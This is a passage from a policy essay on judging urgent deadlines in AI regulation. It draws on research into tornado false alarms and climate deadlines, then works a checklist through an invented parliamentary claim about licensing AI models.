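Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different shares of false alarms, controlling for other differences including the tornadoes' strength and how much warning people had. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in the share of false alarms increased expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. False alarms mattered about as much as the length of the warning, so the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes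 if that meant more false alarms, or by issuing fewer false alarms if that meant missing more tornadoes.

Simmons and Sutter inferred from casualty counts that people had stopped taking shelter. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people directly, within a month of each event, what they had done (*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, 2015). People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they didn't seem to know that their counties had more. Nearly two thirds of those who answered rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half the warnings were false.

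Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a county didn't predict whether people protected themselves, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. But about 30% of those surveyed lived in counties where every warning in the previous five years had been false, and the average share of false alarms was nearly 90%. With so little difference between counties, the surveys could easily have missed an effect. The evidence as a whole suggests that false alarms do some harm, but it doesn't show how much.

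The percentages don't carry over to AI policy. A family in Alabama may hear several tornado warnings a year from one agency and learns within the hour whether each was right, while legislators hear about AI deadlines from dozens of companies and campaigners and may not find out for years. Sheltering also takes only minutes, so tornado warnings can be worth obeying even if three in four are wrong, but a licensing law is a far greater burden.

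The direction of the effect probably carries over, and it fits Leicht's account of how safety advocates lost credibility after 2023. If residents can respond to a false-alarm rate they don't consciously notice, legislators may do the same, and one group's careless deadlines would then hurt careful groups too. Staying silent is also risky. Lim and colleagues cite research in which missed tornadoes also lowered trust in the Weather Service.

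Climate deadlines are a closer comparison. In 2018 the UN's climate panel reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Headlines turned the earlier date, then 12 years away, into a deadline for saving the world. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces that history and warns of several side effects.

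Governments facing a climate deadline may try to extend it. They could redefine the target to let temperatures exceed it for a while, or cool the planet artificially without cutting emissions. Talk of an emergency can also help people who want more authoritarian government. A single date draws attention away from whether policies are fair, and it suggests that the harm will come suddenly when most of it is gradual. If the date passes without a visible disaster, people may stop believing climate scientists. These are arguments by Asayama and colleagues, who don't measure how often such effects happen. They also accept that the deadline may have increased the sense of urgency, for example among the young people who joined the school strikes.

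An earlier deadline shows why these cases are hard to judge. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a 2017 *Nature* essay in which seven prominent figures warned that the Paris Agreement's temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions kept rising, or even stayed level, after 2020. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic and then rose again, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C above the pre-industrial average. The essay may well have been right about the stricter goal of 1.5°C, but cutting emissions in 2021 still prevented harm. In *Do We Really Have Only 12 Years to Avoid Climate Disaster?*, Wagner and Samaras similarly call the 12-year deadline "both entirely wrong, and oh so right".

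Most of this criticism applies to AI deadlines for problems that get worse the longer action is delayed. A legislature that has promised a law by December may pass a weak one to meet the date, much as a government might redefine a temperature target. The criticism of false cliff edges doesn't apply to the release of a dangerous model, because that release is a real cliff edge. Advocates can avoid much of the trouble by setting the deadline as "before anyone releases such a model" instead of "by 2027", so that it still holds if the release comes two years later than expected.

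### Matching the response to the closing

Governments have options besides acting fully or waiting. The table ranks four responses by how much a government would lose if the claim were false, from least to most.

| Response | What a false alarm would cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff time and tests | A temporary closing, or any closing unlikely to come before the answer |
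| Build capacity | Salaries, training and equipment that may stand idle | A long lead time, or a temporary closing that will end suddenly |
| Adopt a rule with an expiry date or a trigger | Compliance costs until the rule lapses, or very little if the trigger never comes | A rising cost, and some permanent closings |
| Make a commitment that is hard to undo | Possibly decades under a bad rule | A permanent closing that no reversible measure can prevent |

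A government should start with the first response on the list and move to later ones only if it has to. It can also combine responses, since information and capacity improve any later rule.

A government that waits for more evidence should decide beforehand which results would lead it to act and when it will review them. Otherwise gathering information can become a way to avoid the decision, and the harm done during the wait keeps growing.

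If the window is closing temporarily, building capacity makes sense because the next opening may last only a few weeks, which is too short to train inspectors or draft a bill from scratch.

A trigger lets a legislature agree on a rule before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. For example, a law could require government approval for releases once official testers find that a model can carry out most steps of a serious attack. Someone has to run the tests, though, and have the authority to declare the result. If the danger is an irreversible release, the trigger must also come before it.

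Even when a window is closing permanently, a reversible measure is often enough, such as a one-year ban on releasing a model. Commitments that are hard to undo make most sense when they work because they are permanent. For example, two rival countries won't give up a dangerous project under an agreement that either could leave the next day. Even then, they can agree in advance on how to revise the technical limits.

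### A checklist and an invented claim

Suppose a campaign group tells a national parliament in January 2027, "License AI models by December, or someone will publish one that can shut down the power grid, and then it will be too late." A legislator could ask seven questions.

1. What exactly would become impossible? Parliament would lose the chance to keep that one model away from the public. It could still license later models and make the grid harder to attack, so the closing is permanent but narrow.
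2. What would close the window, and is there any sign of it? Two companies have said that they will let people download their next models. The legislator guesses that there is a 10% chance that these models could shut down the grid, and a 20% chance that a company will publish one before anybody finds out.
3. Could the action be ready in time? A licensing agency would need eighteen months to hire its experts, so it couldn't meet the December deadline. Parliament could pass a one-year ban on publishing large models within weeks.
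4. What would anyone learn by waiting? Engineers could test the models on a copy of the grid's control system within a year. The tests would cost little and would probably settle the question.
5. Is the chance of closing above the threshold? A successful attack would do 100 units of harm, but about half the risk comes from foreign models, so a national rule would prevent only 50. The ban costs 1 unit, which gives a threshold of about 18%. The legislator's 20% is just above it. Licensing costs 5 units, as much as the harm it could be expected to prevent, so it isn't worth adopting on present evidence.
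6. How could Parliament undo it? The ban should expire after a year, and a minister should be able to lift it sooner if the tests find nothing. This matters all the more because a slightly lower guess in the second question would have reversed the answer to the fifth.
7. What would show that the claim was wrong? If the engineers report in December that neither model can shut down the grid, Parliament should let the ban lapse and be more skeptical of the group's next deadline. If one of them can, Parliament should extend the ban and use the test results to write a licensing law.
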